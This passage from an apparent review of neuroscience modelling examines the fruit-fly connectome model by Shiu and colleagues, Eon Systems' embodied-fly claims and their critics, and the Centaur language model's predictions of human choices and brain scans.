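In the hand-built models, a grid cell excites conjunctive cells that share its lattice, and each conjunctive cell excites grid cells whose lattices are shifted in its preferred direction. Vollan and colleagues, cited by Dorrell and Whittington, found this shifted pattern in animals when they estimated the connections between the two kinds of cell from spike timing. No one has yet reported a trained network that integrates its path in this way.

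## Fly-like behaviour from a copied wiring diagram

When modellers copy an animal's wiring, each unit stands for a known cell from the start, whereas researchers who train a network to navigate have to check afterwards whether any of its units resemble an animal's cells. Philip Shiu and colleagues built such a copy from the connectome of an adult fruit fly. Their model predicted fairly well which neurons make the fly extend its proboscis, its feeding mouthpart. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, attached the model to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. The copied wiring accounts for some of the behaviour in the company's video, but trained controllers and hand-chosen settings account for much of the rest.

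### Turning the connectome into a running model

The connectome comes from FlyWire, a project that traced the neurons in electron microscope images of a fly's brain. The connectome has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) used a human-proofread version with 127,400 neurons.

Every neuron in the model follows the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule. Its voltage, v, changes over time according to

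dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

where V is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds and g is the input from other neurons. Without input, the voltage leaks back towards V. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike and resets. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes g in each neuron it reaches by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, up for excitation and down for inhibition, and this change then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds.

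Solving the equation for a single spike through one synapse shows that it raises the voltage of a resting neuron by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so the spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make the neuron fire. Neurons with weaker connections need several active inputs, or one that fires rapidly.

The team used another group's software to predict from the images which transmitter each synapse releases. They treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. About a quarter of the neurons release glutamate, which can either excite or inhibit in flies, so treating them all as inhibitory may be wrong. When the team made glutamate excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

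Nobody trained this network. The team adjusted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and took the others from earlier work on flies.

### From sugar to the proboscis

To simulate the taste of sugar, Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at a chosen average rate. Every other neuron was silent until spikes reached it. The signal passed through the brain's feeding region to premotor neurons, including one called Roundup, and then to MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. The number of neurons that responded rose from 45 when the sugar neurons fired 10 times a second to 455 when they fired 200 times a second.

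Sugar's activation of MN9 is weak evidence for the model on its own, because the team had chosen the synapse strength to make sugar drive MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model's predictions about which neurons carry the signal are more informative. The team activated the most responsive neurons one at a time, then silenced each in turn while the sugar neurons fired. They found 47 neurons that could activate MN9 on their own, and silencing any one of 14 of these clearly weakened MN9's response to sugar. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can trigger extension. All ten responded in the model, and eight activated MN9. Real flies need five of the ten to respond normally to sugar, and the model identified three of those five.

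The team then tested 106 cell types in living flies, using genetic changes that let a light switch on chosen neurons:

| Model's prediction | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | 10 | 1 |
| No extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. Only 14 of them trigger extension, so always guessing "no" would have been right 87% of the time, but it would have missed all 14. The model found ten of these and wrongly picked only one other. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, including these 106, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the 106, the figure was 84%.

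Some of the successful predictions were new. Other researchers had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, but less than bitter-sensing neurons did. When the team activated each group in flies, both reduced the response to weak sugar, but only the bitter-sensing neurons eliminated the response to strong sugar. The team had not adjusted the model to produce either result.

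As a control, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random while keeping their overall distribution. Sugar then activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation that used the real wiring. Most networks of this size therefore don't pass the signal on by chance. The comparison somewhat favoured the real wiring, though, because the team had set the synapse strength to suit it, and a shuffled network might need stronger synapses to carry a signal as far. When the team made every synapse in the real wiring 30% weaker or stronger and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell only to 85% and 88%, respectively.

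Two of the model's failures may come from features of the fly brain that it leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron that inhibits Roundup, so activating it in a fly may release Roundup from constant suppression. The model's neurons are silent at rest, so its Roundup is not suppressed to begin with. Flies also need a cell type called Usnea, but the model wrongly predicts that it is unimportant. The team suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model doesn't include. When they reduced an enzyme that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

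### The fly that Eon built

On 8 March 2026 Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced the embodied fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He credited this to the graph of connections, their strengths, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* repeated the claim that a brain emulation had produced several behaviours in a body for the first time, and contrasted Eon's approach with projects that rely on machine learning.

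Andregg did not explain where the 91% came from. It matches the 2024 paper's success rate, which concerned the effects of activating and silencing neurons in a model without a body. So it would be a mistake to read it as measuring how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

Two days later, Eon Systems described its methods in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in Shiu's model. The program runs the brain for 15 milliseconds, reads the activity of a few chosen neurons and converts it into commands such as "turn" or "groom". It then runs the body for 15 milliseconds before repeating the cycle. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with 87 joints.

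Most of the chosen neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A fly has more than 1,000 of them. Eon used a handful as control handles for movements that other software carries out:

| Behaviour | Copied brain wiring | Interface chosen by Eon | Body controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Sets the activity of the neuron oDN1 | Converts that activity into forward speed | Moves the six legs, after training to imitate real flies |
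| Steering | Sets the activity of DNa01 and DNa02 | Decides how sharply that activity turns the fly | Adjusts the leg movements |
| Grooming | Carries the signal from touch neurons in the antennae to aDN1 | Turns virtual dust into touch signals, and aDN1 activity into a command | Moves the forelegs |
| Feeding | Carries the signal from taste neurons to MN9 | Turns contact with food into taste signals, and MN9 activity into feeding | Makes the visible feeding movement |
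| Response to sight | Receives activity from a separate visual model, with little effect on behaviour | Passes that activity to the matching neurons | No substantial part |
| Escape | Activates escape neurons when visual neurons signal a looming object | Not connected in the demonstration | Not implemented |

The search for food in the video combines several rows of the table. Taste signals pass through the wiring and change the fly's speed and direction, but Eon set the size of those changes by hand. Eon calls the visual activity somewhat "decorative", although it takes up much of the screen.

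The wiring contributes most to grooming and feeding, because Shiu and colleagues had already traced both signals through the brain model and tested parts of them in flies. The video adds little to that evidence. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique published soon after the announcement, argues that the brain could be replaced by a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. With that script, the controllers would produce much the same video. The NeuroMechFly team had already published a similar-looking demonstration without a connectome.

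Eon compares its descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let us predict what the car will do without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a simulation, but seeing a car turn when the wheel turns teaches us very little about the driver, which here is the brain. To learn more, Eon could replace the real wiring with shuffled wiring, keep everything else the same and see whether the simulated fly still grooms and finds food at the right times.

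Srinivas Turaga, who models fly connectomes at the Janelia Research Campus, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network attached to this body might produce a walking fly. Eon hadn't published enough detail to show that its model was more accurate than a random network. Shiu partly agreed, saying that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. In its technical account, Eon also warns against treating the work as proof that structure alone can produce the fly's full range of behaviour. Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation research, responded by asking for agreed definitions and success criteria for such claims.

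### A worm's brain and a rewired fly's

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made the same criticism with their own model. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected a simulated fly body to the connectome of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs. The simulated fly walked after they trained one network to pass sensory signals into the worm network and another to turn its output into leg movements, leaving the worm network itself unchanged.

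This shows that a body can walk convincingly with the wrong brain if a trained network connects them. The worm's wiring may still have contributed. Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network would do equally well, but one of the paper's reviewers pointed out that they had not tested this. Another reviewer noted that worms crawl by rhythmic undulation, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits to time the steps. The experiment also differs from Eon's, which used existing walking controllers and hand-chosen conversions.

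A Chinese team had run a better control shortly before. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the fly connectome as the fixed wiring of a network and trained the properties of its neurons, along with the layers that connect it to a simulated body. The network first imitated an existing walking program and then practised for rewards. The team trained three comparison networks in the same way. One had the fly's connections shuffled so that each neuron kept its number of inputs and outputs, one had entirely random connections, and one was a standard layered network with no fly wiring. They measured how far the body's orientation strayed from its target, in degrees:

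| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Moderate turn, 3 cm/s | Sharp turn, 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Shuffled connections | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random connections | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Standard network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The fly's wiring gave the smallest error throughout and learnt faster. But the shuffled and standard networks also learnt to walk, so walking by itself is no evidence that a model has the right wiring. The evidence is how much better the fly's wiring did. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because every connection in the shuffled and random networks had the same strength, while the fly network used synapse counts. Jin and colleagues report that the fly wiring still did better when they removed this difference.

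They also treated glutamate as excitatory, the opposite of Shiu's choice. In Shiu's untrained model, that change eliminated a correct prediction, but the trained network still walked well. Training can probably compensate for a wrong sign by adjusting other properties of the neurons. If so, a trained model's good performance is weak evidence that its builders got such details right.

### The same wiring with different activity

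A wiring diagram may not determine what a circuit does. Suppose a neuron has ten synapses onto itself, and each passes back a fixed fraction of the neuron's activity at every time step. If the fraction is 0.1, the activity stays constant, so the neuron can remember a signal. If it is 0.09, only 12% of the activity remains after 20 steps. If it is 0.11, the activity grows nearly sevenfold in the same time. An electron microscope would show the same ten synapses in all three cases.

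In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar study this problem in larger networks. A "teacher" network stands for the real nervous system. A "student" network has the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, and learns to reproduce the teacher's activity. They find that the connectome is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a given task. But recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's throughout the network, and their theory helps to choose which neurons to record.

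In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types, including the T4 and T5 cells that detect motion. They took the connections from connectomes and the sign of each connection from data on transmitters and receptors. This left 734 unknown parameters, which describe each cell type's response speed and resting voltage, and the strength of one synapse between each pair of connected types. They set these by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neurons.

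The team trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with the results of 26 studies. Together, these versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. They also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells respond to particular directions of motion. When the team then tried random values for the unknown numbers, the predicted preferences for light or dark were still largely correct, but the predictions of direction were poor.

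This difference makes sense because whether light excites a cell depends mainly on the signs of the connections between the eye and that cell, which the model already had. Detecting direction depends on timing, and the wiring diagram shows where a cell's inputs come from but not how long they take to arrive. In the trained model, a T4 cell receives fast excitation from one place and delayed inhibition from a neighbouring one, so movement in one direction excites the cell before the inhibition arrives.

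Even the trained versions differed. One type of T4 cell, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies, but it preferred upward motion in only some versions. In others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. All three groups had the same wiring and training task, and their average task errors (5.297, 5.316 and 5.357) differed by only about 1%. In the versions where T4c preferred downward motion, two types of cell that inhibit it had swapped their preferences for light and dark. A recording of T4c would therefore identify both the correct group and the right preferences for the two inhibitory cell types.

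How well wiring predicts activity also depends on how densely the neurons are connected. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then tried to predict the networks' activity from their connections and the task. The median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when only 10% of possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. With rough estimates of connection strength as well, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. Real brains are sparsely connected, which is encouraging for models like these.

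These results help explain why Shiu's simple model works as well as it does. Most of its tests check whether activity in one neuron raises or lowers activity in another, which depends heavily on connections and signs. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, and warn that it may simulate precise timing poorly. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, calls this kind of simulation "a twin of the wiring", run under assumed dynamics in a single state. A living fly's responses change with hunger, arousal and experience.

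### The missing nerve cord

Eon's model leaves out the roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord that turn the brain's commands into leg movements. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) now maps the brain and nerve cord together in one adult female fly. Co-first author Helen Yang told Neuroscience News (*Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*) that earlier, separate maps had made it hard to understand how information moves between the brain and the body.

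The new map suggests that much control is local. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that the neurons controlling a body part usually receive their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part. Weaker long-range connections link these loops, and central brain regions influence the loops only weakly. Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, said it was "kind of a mystery" how those regions affect behaviour so much.

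Eon's plan of sending a few commands from the brain to local controllers is therefore defensible as a rough picture of how a fly works. But if the nerve cord controls much of walking, a model without it can't show that wiring produces the gait. A model of the whole nervous system could test this, as long as it doesn't include a trained walking controller.

The claim about local control needs testing too. Bates and colleagues estimated each neuron's influence by simulating how signals travel through the map, so their estimates also rest on assumptions about how neurons behave. Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that anatomy might not always predict behaviour. Researchers have found mismatches between wiring and activity in flies and roundworms.

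### Why these models behave as they do

Experimenters can often find the mechanism behind a result in Shiu and colleagues' model by silencing neurons. Two groups of touch neurons in the antenna, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that helps trigger grooming, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that JO-CE would activate aBN1 strongly but JO-F would not, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The team then found three inhibitory neurons that receive input from JO-F and connect to aBN1. Silencing them in the model allowed JO-F to activate aBN1. In Eon's fly, the controllers explain the leg movements, but outsiders could not trace how brain activity selected each action because the company had released the brain model's code without the code that connected it to the body.

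The wiring in Shiu's model is copied from a fly, and the model can't explain why evolution and development produced it. Modellers can still find out which features of the wiring matter. In Jin's experiment, the shuffled network kept each neuron's number of connections and did much better than the random one, but worse than the real wiring. So the number of connections per neuron seems to account for part of the real wiring's advantage over the random network, and the choice of partners for another part. In the visual model, the team found how the upward and downward solutions differ, but not why a given training run settles on one rather than the other.

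The evidence for the brain model is strongest for the feeding and grooming circuits, because Shiu's team checked individual neurons in living flies. The walking in Eon's video isn't comparable evidence, since a controller trained to copy flies will move like a fly whichever neurons send it commands. Even the grooming circuit was not settled when the paper appeared, because nobody had silenced the three inhibitory neurons in a real fly to see whether JO-F would then activate aBN1.

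## Centaur: a language model that predicts human choices and brain scans

Marcel Binz of Helmholtz Munich and his colleagues made Centaur by taking Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on text, and training it further on the choices people made in psychology experiments. Unlike the units in the fly models, Centaur's units don't correspond to cells. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than nearly all the specialised models the team compared it with. After the further training, its internal activity also became better at predicting people's brain scans, although the training included no brain data. The team reported this improvement but did not explain it.

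### Ten million choices in plain text

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, largely on learning and decision-making. The team rewrote every experiment as text. In one experiment, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The text gives the instructions, then describes each tree, the key the participant pressed and the resulting points.

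The team left Llama's roughly 70 billion weights as they were and added a small number of new ones, using a technique called quantized low-rank adaptation (QLoRA). If X is the input to a layer and W is the layer's table of weights, the layer's output in Llama is XW. In Centaur it is

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are two much smaller tables and α sets how much they count. Suppose a layer has 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, so that W holds 64 million weights. L₁ has only 8 columns and L₂ only 8 rows, so they hold 64,000 weights each. Across the whole model, these additions, called adapters, amount to 0.15% of the number of weights in Llama.

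Training adjusted only the adapters. It counted only errors in predicting participants' choices, so Centaur did not learn to imitate the wording of the instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor. When the team trained the model for longer, it began to overfit.

### New people, new stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They scored each model by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a person made, so lower scores are better. A score of 0.44 means that the model typically gave the person's choice a probability of e^(−0.44), or about 64%.

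The team then tried experiments that differed more and more from those in Psych-101. The table gives the scores, with the typical probabilities in brackets:

| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psych-101 experiments | The participants | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Two-step task | The story: magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
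| Maggie's farm | Three options instead of two | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | The whole subject | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None |

Each cognitive model in this comparison is a short set of equations that psychologists wrote for one kind of task. Centaur outperformed these models in all but one of the experiments for which the team had a cognitive model.

Each cognitive model had a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Centaur reads a participant's whole record up to the current choice, so it can adapt to that person's habits. On Maggie's farm, the cognitive model scored 38%, hardly better than the 33% expected from guessing among three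 options. The team had set its parameters using a two-option task, so the low score may only mean that those parameters transfer badly.

Llama is a fairer comparison because it gets the same text. Centaur beat it in every experiment, so the adapters learned something that carries over to new people and new stories. The team also made a smaller version, Minitaur, from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. It did well on experiments close to its training data but was less reliable on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that Centaur's generality depends partly on what the larger Llama had already learned.

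### Predicting choices without the task

A model can predict choices well without any information about the task. If a participant repeats the previous choice 80% of the time, a model based only on this habit would score 0.50. The cognitive models averaged 0.56 on Psych-101, but this comparison is rough because experiments differ in how predictable they are.

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested whether Centaur relies on such habits. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when they removed the information about the task, but it did poorly on other tasks when they removed the history of choices. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from the way each choice depends on earlier ones.

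Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further on the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best. They changed its input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.
- They removed everything except the list of keys the participant had pressed.

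Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading. It did so on two tasks when given only the list of keys. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The misleading instruction is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the participant in the record often pressed keys other than the one in the instruction. A person asked to guess the next key would soon disregard the instruction too. The first few trials would be a better test, because the record would not yet include key presses that conflict with the instruction.

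The result with the list of keys is harder to explain away, because the list doesn't mention gardens, trees or points. On two tasks, patterns in the order of people's choices were enough to beat models designed for the task. This counts against the cognitive models as well as Centaur, because people do tend to repeat their choices, and a good model should include that. Centaur still did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it does use some information about the task.

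### Simulated participants

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than simulating a series of choices, because each prediction is based on the person's real earlier choices, so the model's errors don't build up. In a simulation, the model works from its own earlier choices instead. Binz and colleagues consider simulation a much stronger test and ran it on three tasks.

In the horizon task, people choose repeatedly between two options with unknown rewards. Centaur's average reward was 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8, and it tried uncertain options about as readily as people do. In the two-step task, its simulated participants showed the same range of learning strategies as real ones. In a game about predicting other players, Centaur predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and artificial ones 35% of the time. The people in the original study were also better at predicting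 human players.

Namazova and colleagues found larger differences from people. In one task, one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials these rates swap. They ran Centaur with 32 random seeds, and on average it shifted only weakly towards the better option after the swap. Some simulated participants kept choosing the old option every time, while others seemed to choose at random. Llama predicted choices less accurately than Centaur but adapted better to the swap. The team compared these runs with data from a standard learning model rather than human data, but earlier studies had found that people and animals switch after several trials.

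A model that repeats choices would fail in a similar way. It would predict a participant's recorded choices well except when the participant switches, but it would never switch when generating its own choices. Some of Centaur's runs resemble this pattern, which is consistent with Xie and Zhu's findings but doesn't prove that repetition is the cause.

Namazova and colleagues also simulated the horizon task. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur did not show this difference. Both teams may be right, since a model can match people's average reward and average exploration without showing it. But psychologists designed the task to measure this difference, so matching the averages is a poor substitute for reproducing it.

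The team's third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101. Participants have to work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur persisted with old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people did.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues ran their own simple tests on Centaur. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. In a news report for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) cites critics who complain that Centaur can recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman speed.

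Nothing in Centaur's design makes it forget digits, because, unlike Choo's spiking memory model, it can look back at the exact digits in its prompt, which can hold about 32,000 tokens. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted people's response times better than Llama's did, but this only shows that Centaur can identify the choices people find hard. The digit test is fair because the abstract of the *Nature* paper claims that Centaur can simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

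### Fitting a map from Centaur to the brain

The brain-scan result came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly by tracking changes in blood oxygen. Binz and colleagues used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. They gave Centaur the text of each session, recorded its internal activity before every choice and after every outcome, and tried to predict the scans from these recordings.

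Centaur's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular brain region. The team therefore fitted a separate linear map for each person and region. Each map predicts the region's activity by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results.

As a simplified example, suppose that Centaur has only two numbers, and that a region's activity is 2 when they are (1, 0) and −1 when they are (0, 1). The best weights are then 2 and −1. At three later moments, Centaur's numbers are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the map predicts 1, 4 and −2. If the scanner measured 2, 3 and −2, the correlation between prediction and measurement is 0.94. Researchers often call such a correlation a brain score.

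A map with many weights can fit noise, so the team fitted each map on two blocks of scanning and tested it on a third. They also reduced Centaur's activity to its main patterns of variation and penalised large weights.

Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did at every layer compared. The variables of a conventional cognitive model did much worse than either.

The team ran a second analysis, mainly to check that the training on choices had not damaged Llama's ability to predict brain activity in an unrelated setting. They used scans of five people who each read 1,000 six-word sentences. Centaur did slightly better than Llama when the team pooled all the layers, with an average gain in correlation of 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), but no single layer showed a significant gain. This is good evidence that the training did no serious harm, though it only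 weakly suggests an improvement.

### Other reasons for a high brain score

Studies of other language models give several reasons to distrust brain scores. An influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. The best model, GPT2-XL, has 1.5 billion weights and accounted for all the variation in one of the datasets that was not noise. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings and found simpler explanations for most of its success.

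They focused on scans of people reading short passages, with one scan after each sentence. Earlier studies had randomly divided the sentences between fitting data and test data, so neighbouring sentences from one passage often ended up in different sets. Scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading, so a map can predict a scan in the test data from its neighbours in the fitting data.

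To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that recorded only which passage each scan came from and which scans were close together in time. These features contained no information about the words, but they predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL did. In the dataset's two experiments, they accounted for about 82% and 63% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained. When the team kept whole passages together, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers roughly reversed.

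Feghhi and colleagues also explained why untrained networks, whose weights are random, had scored surprisingly well. Some researchers had taken those scores as a sign that the transformer design is brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues showed that the length of a sentence and its position in the passage accounted for 98% and 100% of what the untrained GPT2-XL predicted. Each word adds a small positive amount to the network's activity, and the researchers had added up the activity for all the words, so longer sentences had larger totals. The network also labels each word with its position, and these labels work without training.

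Training increased how much GPT2-XL explained, but simple features accounted for most of the increase too. When Feghhi and colleagues combined length and position with a fixed vector for each word, these features accounted for 81% and 90% of what the trained model explained. Word senses and sentence structure contributed a little more. In another dataset, of electrical recordings, word position accounted for about 82%, and in the third, GPT2-XL did no better than chance. Feghhi and colleagues warn that complex features might matter more in datasets with many more recordings per person.

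Later studies disagree about how well these scores hold up. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, made 414 comparisons using three datasets. Language-model features beat a simple baseline in 196 of them, but never also beat the best of several stricter controls, which included random numbers and the model's own features shifted in time. Most of the comparisons came from a single dataset, and Jia warns that some of the results are based on few independent recordings. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted brain activity in people who listened to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the scores did not rise and fall across the layers in step with how surprising each word was. They should have done so if the models and the brain share a process of predicting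 words. The scores may instead reflect word meanings that both the models and the brain track.

### Whether these problems affect Centaur

None of these studies tested Centaur, and some of their findings don't apply to it. Binz and colleagues held out a whole block of scans in the two-step task, so the map could not rely on immediately neighbouring scans. Every sentence in the reading task had six words, so sentence length can't explain the scores.

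The main claim also compares two models. Llama and Centaur read the same words in the same order, so both had access to any information about timing or position. This confound could raise both scores but would not easily explain why Centaur's was higher.

Simple features of the task are a more likely explanation. A person's brain activity during the two-step task depends partly on which option they chose and whether it was rewarded. Training a network to predict choices would probably make it represent these events clearly. The method could have made this matter more, because the team kept only enough patterns to cover 95% of the variation in a model's activity. This step might have removed a faint signal for whether the last choice was rewarded from Llama but kept a stronger one in Centaur.

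To test this, researchers could list the obvious features of each trial, such as the choice, the outcome and whether the participant repeated the previous choice. They would fit one map with these features alone and another with Centaur's activity added. If Centaur's advantage over Llama disappeared once both models' maps included the features, a few ordinary variables would explain it. The cognitive model's poor score is some evidence against this explanation, because its variables also follow choices and rewards. But Centaur provided far more numbers for the map to combine than the cognitive model did, and Binz and colleagues credit the richness of Centaur's activity. Among the networks trained to navigate, those with more varied activity also tended to predict brain cells better.

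### From Centaur to a readable model

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues praise Psych-101 as a resource but argue that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation, and that psychologists mainly want explanatory theories. They would therefore not be satisfied even if Centaur forgot digits as people do. They also say that nobody had subjected Centaur to severe tests, which target the particular effects that distinguish one theory from another. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's makers compare outputs without justifying the assumption that similar outputs make a system human-like.

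Binz and colleagues had already conceded part of this criticism. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025), they wrote that highly predictive models "offer limited insight into the underlying cognitive mechanisms". The *Nature* paper describes the next step as turning Centaur into a unified theory. They respond that a model nobody understands can still help people find a theory they do understand, and they tried this on one task.

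In that task, participants see two products and decide which is better. Four experts, who are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, have approved or rejected each product. The team prompted DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain people's choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more approvals and break ties by following the best expert. This rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. The rule's score on the Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit and penalizes adjustable parameters, was 181.7, against 72.5 for Centaur.

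The team then examined the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest, a method called scientific regret minimization. In all of them, the participant had picked the product with fewer approvals but with the support of a better expert. So people did not use the best experts only to break ties. The team replaced the strict rule with a blend, in which each expert's approval is worth

σ × (1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125) + (1 − σ) × 1

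with the largest number for the best expert. The parameter σ runs from 0, where all experts count equally, to 1, where better experts always outweigh worse ones.

Suppose only the best expert approves product A, while the two worst approve product B. The strict rule favours B by two approvals to one. In the blend, A is worth 1 and B is worth 2 − 1.625σ, so a person with σ above about 0.62 should tend to choose A. The blend scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, with two adjustable numbers per person instead of 70 billion weights. This meets the standard that Gao and Ganguli took from Feynman, because anyone can work out, without running Centaur, when a person will go against the majority.

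The team found the pattern and scored the new model on the same participants, so the model still needs to be tested on others. The result also comes from a single task. Binz and colleagues automated the procedure for that task, using a language model to propose revisions, and the best resulting model also scored 71.7. However, researchers may not need Centaur for such discoveries. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a method by Rmus and colleagues in which an ordinary language model writes cognitive models as code. Some of these matched or exceeded Centaur without any training on human choices.

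### What the adapters changed

The blend of rules may explain how people choose between products, but it doesn't explain how Centaur predicts their choices. That question is still open, and Binz and colleagues leave the study of Centaur's internal representations to future work.

Researchers have an unusually good starting point because Centaur differs from Llama only in its adapters, so disabling all of them restores Llama. They could disable the adapters one layer at a time and measure both the choice predictions and the brain scores. If the two fell together, the same changes probably improved both. If the brain scores fell but the choice predictions stayed accurate, the better match to the brain would need a separate explanation.

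The source of the improvement is partly known, because the two models differ only in the training on Psych-101. But Psych-101 contains both descriptions of tasks and long records of people's habits, and either might have improved the brain scores. A team could train new adapters on the lists of key presses alone. If the scores still rose, the task descriptions would not be necessary for the improvement. Training several sets of adapters from different starting values would also show whether the improvement comes from the training method or is specific to the one set that Binz and colleagues released.

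A better score than Llama's at predicting brain scans is weak evidence of how close Centaur is to a human brain. Feather and colleagues would compare the difference between Centaur and a person with the differences between people. This is difficult in the two-step task, where participants made different choices and saw different outcomes. It would be easier with the reading data, because researchers could use one reader's scans to predict another's response to the same sentence. But in that task, the training on choices made hardly any difference.

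## Modular addition: a sudden ability traced to its algorithm

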